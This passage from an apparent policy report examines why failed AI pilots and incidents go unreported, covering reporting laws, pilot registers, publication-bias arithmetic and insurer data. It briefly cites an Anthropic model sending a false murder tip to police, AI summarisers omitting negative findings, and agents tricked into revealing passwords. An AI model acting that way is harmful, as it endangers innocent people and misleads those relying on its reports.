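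Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It publishes the reports, though companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential business information. Outsiders can therefore look up individual crashes without relying on news coverage.

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage. A rule that requires companies to report failures does not provide the denominator for a failure rate unless it also requires them to report that figure.

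Companies can also leave things out of a compulsory report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator did not mention the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The regulator could prove the omission because there was video of the crash. An insurer's failed claims tool would probably not leave such clear evidence outside the company.

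### Mine safety records in financial reports

Since 2010, US law has required SEC-registered mine owners to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records online, so the law only put them where investors were more likely to see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the affected mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. The new duty reduced safety citations by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%. Mine operators report injuries themselves, and some may have become less willing to record them, but citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell.

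Allmendinger and colleagues cite this as evidence that public disclosure can reduce harm. They also cite a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

Vaguer reporting duties seem to work less well. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues review, companies that warned investors about cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure. A mine's injury count is harder to replace with boilerplate, and the results of an AI pilot could be too, if the rules required figures.

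### AI reporting rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or welfare decisions, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Deployers of these systems also have some reporting duties. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office.

The first of these duties has not yet taken effect in practice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

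California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty from 2027, with a 72-hour limit.

Two voluntary schemes also exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme in 2024 for organisations to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

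| Rule or scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | To whom | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Providers, and deployers in some cases | National authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Providers | EU AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| SB 53 | In force | Developers of the most powerful models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries due from 2027 |
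| RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish reports |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Running | Member companies | One another | Members decide |
| MITRE scheme | Running | Organisations that choose to take part | MITRE and other participants | Mainly for participants |

Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. They also note that reports under the EU's two duties go to different bodies, which do not have to combine them. They add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

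The American laws are narrower still. Under one provision of SB 53, for example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, so it would not count under that provision.

### A failed pilot that harms nobody

Suppose a European city tries a tool that picks out welfare claims for fraud checks. After three months, staff find that most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong, and the city drops the tool. Staff had checked every case by hand before acting, so nobody lost any money.

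The city would not have to report this under any of these rules. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and they would not require a report anyway because there was no serious incident. The American laws cover only developers of very powerful models. The city is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, though it could voluntarily send an account to MITRE. The trial-results law would not apply even if the city were in the United States, because the tool is not a drug or a medical device.

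Another part of the AI Act comes closer to covering such a pilot. A provider that tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market must register the test with the authorities. It must also tell the national authority if it suspends or ends the test, and report the final outcome. This would give the EU a register of some AI pilots, including failed ones.

Only the authorities can see these registrations, though, unless the provider agrees to make them public. The duty to register also covers only systems that are not yet on the market, so a city trying out a finished product would have nothing to register.

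### A required reason for retirement

One of the cheapest ways to extend reporting to harmless failures would be to add a field to the US federal inventory, which lists retired AI uses without explaining why they ended. Agencies could choose one or more reasons from a short list (such as poor accuracy, danger to people, no measurable benefit, cost, lack of use or replacement by a better tool) and add a sentence of detail. The 2025 inventory has 314 retired entries, so at an hour each, the work for the whole government would take one employee about two months.

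Agencies could fill in the field with whichever reason is least embarrassing. For instance, they could call a tool too expensive without mentioning that its errors caused the high cost. Auditors could discourage this by comparing a sample of entries with internal files, as the Government Accountability Office already does for other parts of the inventory.

The office found that several agencies had recorded no lessons from discontinued tools, so those files may be empty. If so, with a required field, staff would at least have to write down the reason while the people who knew it still worked at the agency.

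### Registering pilots in advance

A register could list each pilot before it starts, with the product and version, what the organisation will measure, and its reporting deadline. In Dye's model, this would make a bad result harder to hide. It would also provide the missing count of pilots needed to calculate a disclosure rate.

The medical evidence suggests that registration alone would not be enough, since about four in five registered AI studies had disclosed nothing after three years. A duty to post results would probably help, and so would a penalty for ignoring it. For example, a finance ministry could refuse to fund a department's next AI pilot until the department had reported on the last one.

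Registration might discourage experiments. A manager who would quietly test a tool on one team may not bother if a failure would appear on a public website. The number of registered AI studies in medicine is growing, so research can thrive under registration, but that number doesn't include any studies that registration deterred.

Two limits would reduce the problem. Organisations could skip registration for tests that use only past data and affect nobody. The register could also keep an entry confidential until the pilot ends, so staff would not have to defend unfinished work in public.

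Some organisations would try to avoid registration by calling their pilots "proofs of concept", so the rule would have to depend on what the system does, such as whether its output reaches staff who make decisions about real people. Private companies would also object to revealing their plans to competitors. A government could start with its own departments and organisations that receive public money for a pilot, since it can make registration a condition of the funding.

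### A right to publish in public contracts

Some suppliers' standard terms forbid customers from publishing performance data. A public body could refuse such terms and insist on a clause that lets it publish its evaluation, including error rates.

Suppliers may raise their prices or decline to bid. They may also fear that a badly run pilot will unfairly damage a good product. A contract could address that fear by giving the supplier a month to comment and requiring the public body to publish the comments with the evaluation. Readers of the dispute over Epic's sepsis model learned more because they could see both sides' definitions. On price, Amazon's cloud division already lets customers publish benchmarks if others can repeat them, so at least one large supplier accepts the risk.

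A contract clause that gives a public body the right to publish a pilot's evaluation doesn't help if the body chooses not to publish. The clause could instead set a date on which the evaluation becomes public unless the body gives a written reason for withholding it. Officials might then commission vaguer evaluations, so the contract would also need to state what the pilot will measure.

### Confidential reports of near misses

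The aviation system could be a model for reporting AI near misses. A nurse who noticed that an AI tool had left an allergy off a medication list could report it to an independent body, which would remove the names and warn other hospitals. The history of the FAA's own scheme suggests that the regulator should not run this body, and an AI supplier would be an even worse choice.

Investigators could learn more from an AI system's records than from a flight crew's memory. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. But the records may contain patients' names or trade secrets, and removing these takes more work than anonymizing an aviation report by returning the strip of paper that identifies the reporter.

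The body would also have to decide whether to name the product. To win the industry's support in the 1970s, the aviation system's designers left aircraft makes and models out of its database, which did not include them until 1995. An AI database could make the same concession to suppliers, but then a hospital could not check whether other customers had reported the tool it was about to buy.

Legal risk is harder to remove for AI reports than it was in aviation. The FAA could promise not to fine a pilot because it imposes the fines. A hospital that reports an AI near miss may worry more about a lawsuit from a patient or its supplier, which no regulator can rule out by itself. Legislators would have to protect the reports, much as the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps reports that hospitals send to approved safety organisations out of most lawsuits.

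Such protection could also help an organisation hide its mistakes from the people it has harmed. The 2005 law protects the report but not the patient's original medical record, so a patient can still use the record in court. An AI law could likewise leave a system's original logs unprotected and, like the aviation system, exclude crimes and accidents.

Legal protection would not produce complete reporting, as the hospital studies show. A confidential system also depends on somebody recognising a danger. If a transcription tool made no serious errors but saved doctors no time, nobody would have a near miss to report, and other hospitals would learn of the failure only through a pilot register or a published evaluation.

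## What missing failures do to safety knowledge

Registers and reporting duties cost money, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much damage missing failures do. Nobody has measured that damage for company pilots. Simple calculations show how large it could be, but most of their inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Research on drug companies shows what firms do when they hear of a rival's failure.

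### How far a success rate can drift

Let s be the share of pilots that succeed, a the probability that a success becomes public, and b the probability that a failure does. The success rate that outsiders see is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose a quarter of pilots succeed, and organisations publish 60% of their successes but only 5% of their failures. Out of 400 pilots, they would publish 60 of the 100 successes and 15 of the 300 failures. Outsiders would see 60 successes in 75 results, a success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 25%.

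The size of the distortion depends on the ratio of a to b. If organisations published 12% of successes and 1% of failures, outsiders would see far fewer results, but the success rate among them would still be 80%.

| True success rate | Visible rate if a = b | If a is 3 times b | If a is 12 times b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 92% |

A threefold gap in publication rates is realistic, since Franco and colleagues found a gap of about that size between strong and null results in survey experiments. The ratio can also differ between products, which makes comparing them risky. A tool that works half the time has a visible success rate of 50% if its customers publish good and bad results equally often, but a tool that works a tenth of the time can reach 57% if its customers hide most failures.

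Small biases can produce large ratios. Scargle's *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* lists 14 steps between starting a study and including its data in a later analysis, and people's decisions at each step may depend on the result. If successes had a 95% chance of passing each step and failures had an 85% chance, about 49% of successes and 10% of failures would get through all 14.

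Psychology journals give a rough measure of how strongly publication favors positive results. In a Registered Report, the journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but 44% of 71 Registered Reports. If selection explained the whole difference, positive results would have been about 30 times as likely as negative ones to reach a standard journal. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and some may turn a null result positive by changing the analysis.

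The formula also counts every published success as real. The same article describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Researchers claimed to have beaten traditional methods in 93% of the papers, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. A company can make a pilot look better than it is in the same way, by comparing an AI helpdesk with an understaffed human one.

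AI systems that read the literature can pass these distortions on. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that such systems can omit negative findings when they summarise research, and that each stage of an automated research process builds on the one before. A manager who asks a chatbot whether a tool works may therefore get a summary even more favourable than the published record.

### How often organisations repeat a failure

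Suppose organisations try the same unsuitable tool one after another, and each failure has an independent 5% chance of becoming public. On average, the first public failure will be the 20th. If the chance is b, the average is 1/b, so it drops to five if organisations publish 20% of their failures.

How soon a failure becomes public depends heavily on luck. If each failure has a 5% chance of becoming public, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first 14 does, but also a 36% chance that none of the first 20 does. If none did and each pilot cost $1 million, as the airline's bag cameras did, 20 organisations would have spent $20 million without leaving a public warning.

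Real failures are not independent. Suppose half of all tools come with contracts that stop customers from publishing failures, while customers of the other half publish 10% of theirs. The average publication rate is still 5%, but a tool in the first half can fail any number of times without a public report. Many organisations also run their pilots at the same time, so a report on one comes too late for the others.

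Rare faults take longer to become known. If a serious fault appears in one failed pilot in ten, and organisations publish 5% of failures, it takes an average of 200 failed pilots for the fault to become public.

### What the missing trials could contain

Outsiders rarely know a or b. They can still work out the highest and lowest success rates that fit the published results, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using such bounds to study AI incidents.

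Of the 136 older AI trials that Maru followed, 41 had disclosed results. About 33 of those 41 would be positive if they matched the 81% rate that Han and colleagues found among published AI trials. The success rate for all 136 would then be between 24% (33 trials), if the other 95 all failed, and 94% (128 trials), if they all succeeded.

These limits are 70 percentage points apart, which is the share of trials with no results. To narrow the gap to 20 points, researchers would need results from 80% of the trials. For company pilots, where nobody knows how many there were, the lower limit could be close to zero.

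Further assumptions narrow the range. If teams are at least as likely to publish a success as a failure, the true success rate is at most 80%, the rate among the disclosed trials. If they are also at most three times as likely to publish a success as a failure, the true rate is at least 58%. Raising that limit to 12 times lowers the minimum to 26%. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much more likely teams are to publish successes than failures, which nobody has measured for AI trials.

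Published trials reveal even less about rare dangers. If none of the 41 had found a dangerous fault, the share of all 136 that found one could still be anywhere from zero to 70%. Few people would believe 70%, but the published trials can't rule out 5%, or about seven trials.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Rosenthal's *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* calculates how many hidden null results would overturn a published finding. It starts from each study's Z score, which measures how far the result is from "no effect" relative to the expected random error. A score of 1.645 is just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

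To combine several studies, researchers add their Z scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies. Hidden studies with a score of zero add nothing to the sum but increase the number of studies, so they lower the combined score. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, explain how to find the number of such studies that would bring the combined score down to 1.645. For k published studies, it is

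(sum of Z scores)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Ten studies that are each just significant have a sum of 16.45, so their fail-safe number is 270.6 / 2.706 − 10 = 90. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if the number exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 here. These ten studies pass easily.

The result depends on the hidden studies averaging zero. If they found harm, far fewer would be enough. Six hidden studies with scores of −1.645 would reduce the sum to 6.58, and dividing by the square root of 16 gives 1.645. So six studies that found harm would lower the combined score as much as 90 null ones, and ten would bring it to zero.

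Scargle showed that the method also goes wrong in Rosenthal's own extreme case. In that case, 1,000 studies test a useless treatment, and journals publish the 50 with the highest scores. By the fail-safe calculation, overturning the finding would take about 78 hidden studies for every published one, but there are only 19. A reviewer who thought 78 implausible would wrongly conclude that the treatment worked.

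This objection is older than Rosenthal's 1979 paper. *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research* (Heene, 2010) quotes a 1978 comment by Elashoff on a claim that it would take 65,000 hidden studies to cancel 345 published ones. Elashoff replied that 345 would be enough if the hidden results were negative. Researchers kept using the fail-safe number, and Heene found it in 520 reviews published between 1979 and 2008 that combined earlier studies.

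The method suits AI pilots even less, because most pilots produce no Z score. It also assumes the effect is the same size in every study, but an AI tool may help patients in one hospital and harm them in another. Even a correct fail-safe number would not measure how often the tool fails or how serious the failures are.

### Errors that somebody caught

Srivastava and Sah divide the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

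expected loss = probability of a failure × probability that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The second part depends on safeguards, such as a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. Incident records cover only the failures that got past the safeguards. Suppose two hospitals use different AI tools to draft medication lists.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with a dangerous error | 2% | 0.2% |
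| Errors that the pharmacist misses | 5% | 50% |
| Patients harmed per 1,000 lists | 1 | 1 |
| Patients harmed per 1,000 lists without the check | 20 | 2 |

The two hospitals have the same incident rate. If both stopped the pharmacist's check to save money, tool A would harm ten times as many patients as tool B. Managers could foresee this only if they had records of the errors that pharmacists caught. Pilots are a good source of these records because staff often check a new tool closely. If a hospital doesn't publish them, the first public evidence of a tool's fault may be an injury at another hospital.

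Judging the safeguard itself also requires records of the errors it caught. If a pharmacist catches 19 errors out of 20, the check looks useless when the hospital reports only the one that caused harm, and perfect when it publicises only the 19 catches.

One well-documented disaster can't replace these records. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after new software reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of about 98% for each software deployment. They assume values for the other two parts of the formula and treat the actual loss as the average loss. Calculating a real failure rate would require counting the firm's other deployments, including those that went smoothly.

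### The data insurers need

Insurers need the same information to price AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared database of harms, near misses and lawsuits. It would record the product version, the underlying model, the estimated loss, the cause, and whether the failure happened before or after deployment. Several of its authors work for insurers, and the lead author's employer specialises in AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market.

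According to the report, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 came from existing policies that neither mention the risk nor include it in the price. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies.

Without failure data, insurers struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose careful firms lose an average of $1,000 a year to AI failures, careless firms lose $9,000, and there are equal numbers of each. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge at least $5,000. Careful firms will find this too expensive and leave, and the average loss among the remaining customers will rise to $9,000.

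Anaesthesia shows how shared records can improve safety. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying confidential claims to find safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that many people regard the project as a major cause of the decline, though other medical advances probably contributed.

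An insurers' database would still miss many failed pilots. Trout and colleagues note that companies don't deploy agents that are incapable of a task, so insurers have little interest in such failures. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Publishing failures helps only if other organisations act on them. Krieger (2021) tested this in *Trials and Terminations*, using 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Drug companies register their trials and usually announce when they drop a project, so Krieger could see when rivals received the news.

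Krieger compared how often companies stopped a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often they stopped similar projects when there was no such news. The comparison accounted for the disease and each project's time in phase II.

| Rival project that failed | Change in the rate of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | +109% |
| Different disease, same biological target | +17% |
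| Same disease, different biological target | No significant change |

A closely related failure raised the share of projects that companies stopped each quarter from an average of 1.2% to roughly 2.5%. In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug and named Incyte's failure as a reason.

Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time. To check for this, Krieger looked only at projects that had probably not yet finished their own first phase II trial, and found similar effects. Companies did not respond to phase II failures when their own project had already reached phase III, presumably because they had better evidence of their own by then.

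In a rough simulation where companies didn't learn from rivals, they stopped 5.1% fewer projects, and trials ran for 1,683 more project-quarters in total. Krieger estimates that this learning redirected more than $2 billion. The study can't show whether companies were right to stop, and some may have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

Even drug companies let many projects lapse without an announcement. When Krieger also counted projects with no further activity, the stopping rate rose from 1.2% to 4% per quarter, though the main results barely changed.

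The closest AI equivalent of "same disease, same target" is the same tool used for the same job. A hospital would learn most from another hospital's pilot of the same sepsis model, and much less from a bank's pilot of a different product. But an AI pilot depends on local data, staff and procedures, so close matches may be rarer than among drug trials. Krieger asks how informative failures are when a product combines many technologies, and whether hiring, patents or rumours could replace public news of a failure. No comparable study has answered those questions for AI pilots.

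### How quickly failures go out of date

AI models improve so fast that a failed pilot from 2024 may be a poor guide to a product on sale in late 2026. Two experiments by the evaluator METR illustrate this. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

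METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval: 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks the second experiment probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

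A company that still avoided coding tools in 2026 because of the first result would have relied on old evidence. Later progress was also fast. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. This objection therefore holds for failures of basic ability, where a model was too slow or inaccurate for the job.

Other lessons last longer. METR's first experiment also showed that developers' estimates of the time they saved could be quite unreliable, which is useful to any company that plans to judge a pilot by asking its staff. A better model would not have fixed the problem with the airline's bag cameras, which measured luggage well but didn't speed up boarding. The first experiment also gave METR a baseline for the second.

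Trout and colleagues see rapid change as a reason to share data, because secret data lose their commercial value within months. Rapid change is also a reason to publish quickly and to state the product version. The Epic sepsis study appeared at least a year and a half after the hospital stays it examined. With a similar delay, a report on a chatbot might describe a model that nobody uses anymore. tairc recommends keeping old results public and adding an update when a later version fixes the problem.

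### Bad tools and bad implementation

A pilot can fail because staff had no training or the data were messy. Publishing the failure could then unfairly damage a good product, and another organisation might learn little about how the tool would perform if it used it.

A single, vague report of a failed pilot is weak evidence that the tool is bad, but several reports are much more informative. Suppose a good tool fails in 30% of pilots because of poor implementation, while a bad tool fails in 90%. If a buyer initially thinks the tool is equally likely to be good or bad, one failure raises the probability that it is bad to 75%, and three independent failures raise it to 96%. If two of the three are hidden, the buyer stays at 75% and can't confidently tell a bad tool from a good one that was poorly implemented.

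tairc argues that a report on a failed pilot should describe the exact claim the team tested, the settings, the comparison and the other possible explanations for the result. If poor training caused the failure, the report is still useful to organisations about to make the same mistake.

### Warnings that travel privately

People who need to know about a failure can still hear of it even if it never becomes public. Staff change jobs, consultants work for several clients, and providers hear complaints from many customers. A provider that fixes a software fault for all its customers may prevent more harm than a public report would.

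Private warnings can work well for popular products and well-connected buyers. If a buyer has a 10% chance of hearing about any one failure, it has a 65% chance of hearing about at least one of ten failures. A small hospital with a 1% chance of hearing about each failure has only about a 10% chance of hearing about any of the ten. Providers are also unlikely to tell new customers that earlier ones gave up on the product.

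The objection is therefore strongest for faults that the provider can repair and has a reason to. Private warnings are less useful to regulators and insurers, who need to count failures. They can also stay within one organisation, as United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles did before the TWA crash in 1974.

### Failures that attackers can use

A public report can help criminals if it explains how to make an AI agent reveal passwords or ignore its instructions. That is a good reason not to publish those details, at least until the provider has fixed the weakness. tairc recommends telling those responsible first, agreeing on a timetable and publishing an account later where possible.

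Most failed pilots involve no such secret. Trout and colleagues point out that figures such as how often a model makes things up can't help attackers. That is true of most overall error rates, but details may be more sensitive. A bank could safely publish the share of fraud that its detector missed, but a list of the transactions that got through would show thieves how to evade it. An organization can usually address this risk by removing such details instead of withholding the whole result.

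### Successes that stay hidden

Organisations also hide successes, for example to avoid helping competitors, which can make the success rate among published pilots too low. If a quarter of pilots succeed and organisations publish 5% of successes and 10% of failures, only 14% of the published pilots will be successes.

In METR's second experiment, favourable evidence went missing because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Evidence from medicine and the social sciences suggests that failures go missing there instead. Nobody knows which pattern is more common among company pilots, so nobody can confidently claim that their public success rate is too high.

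It does not apply to warnings about particular dangers, because a hidden success elsewhere can't make up for a missing warning.
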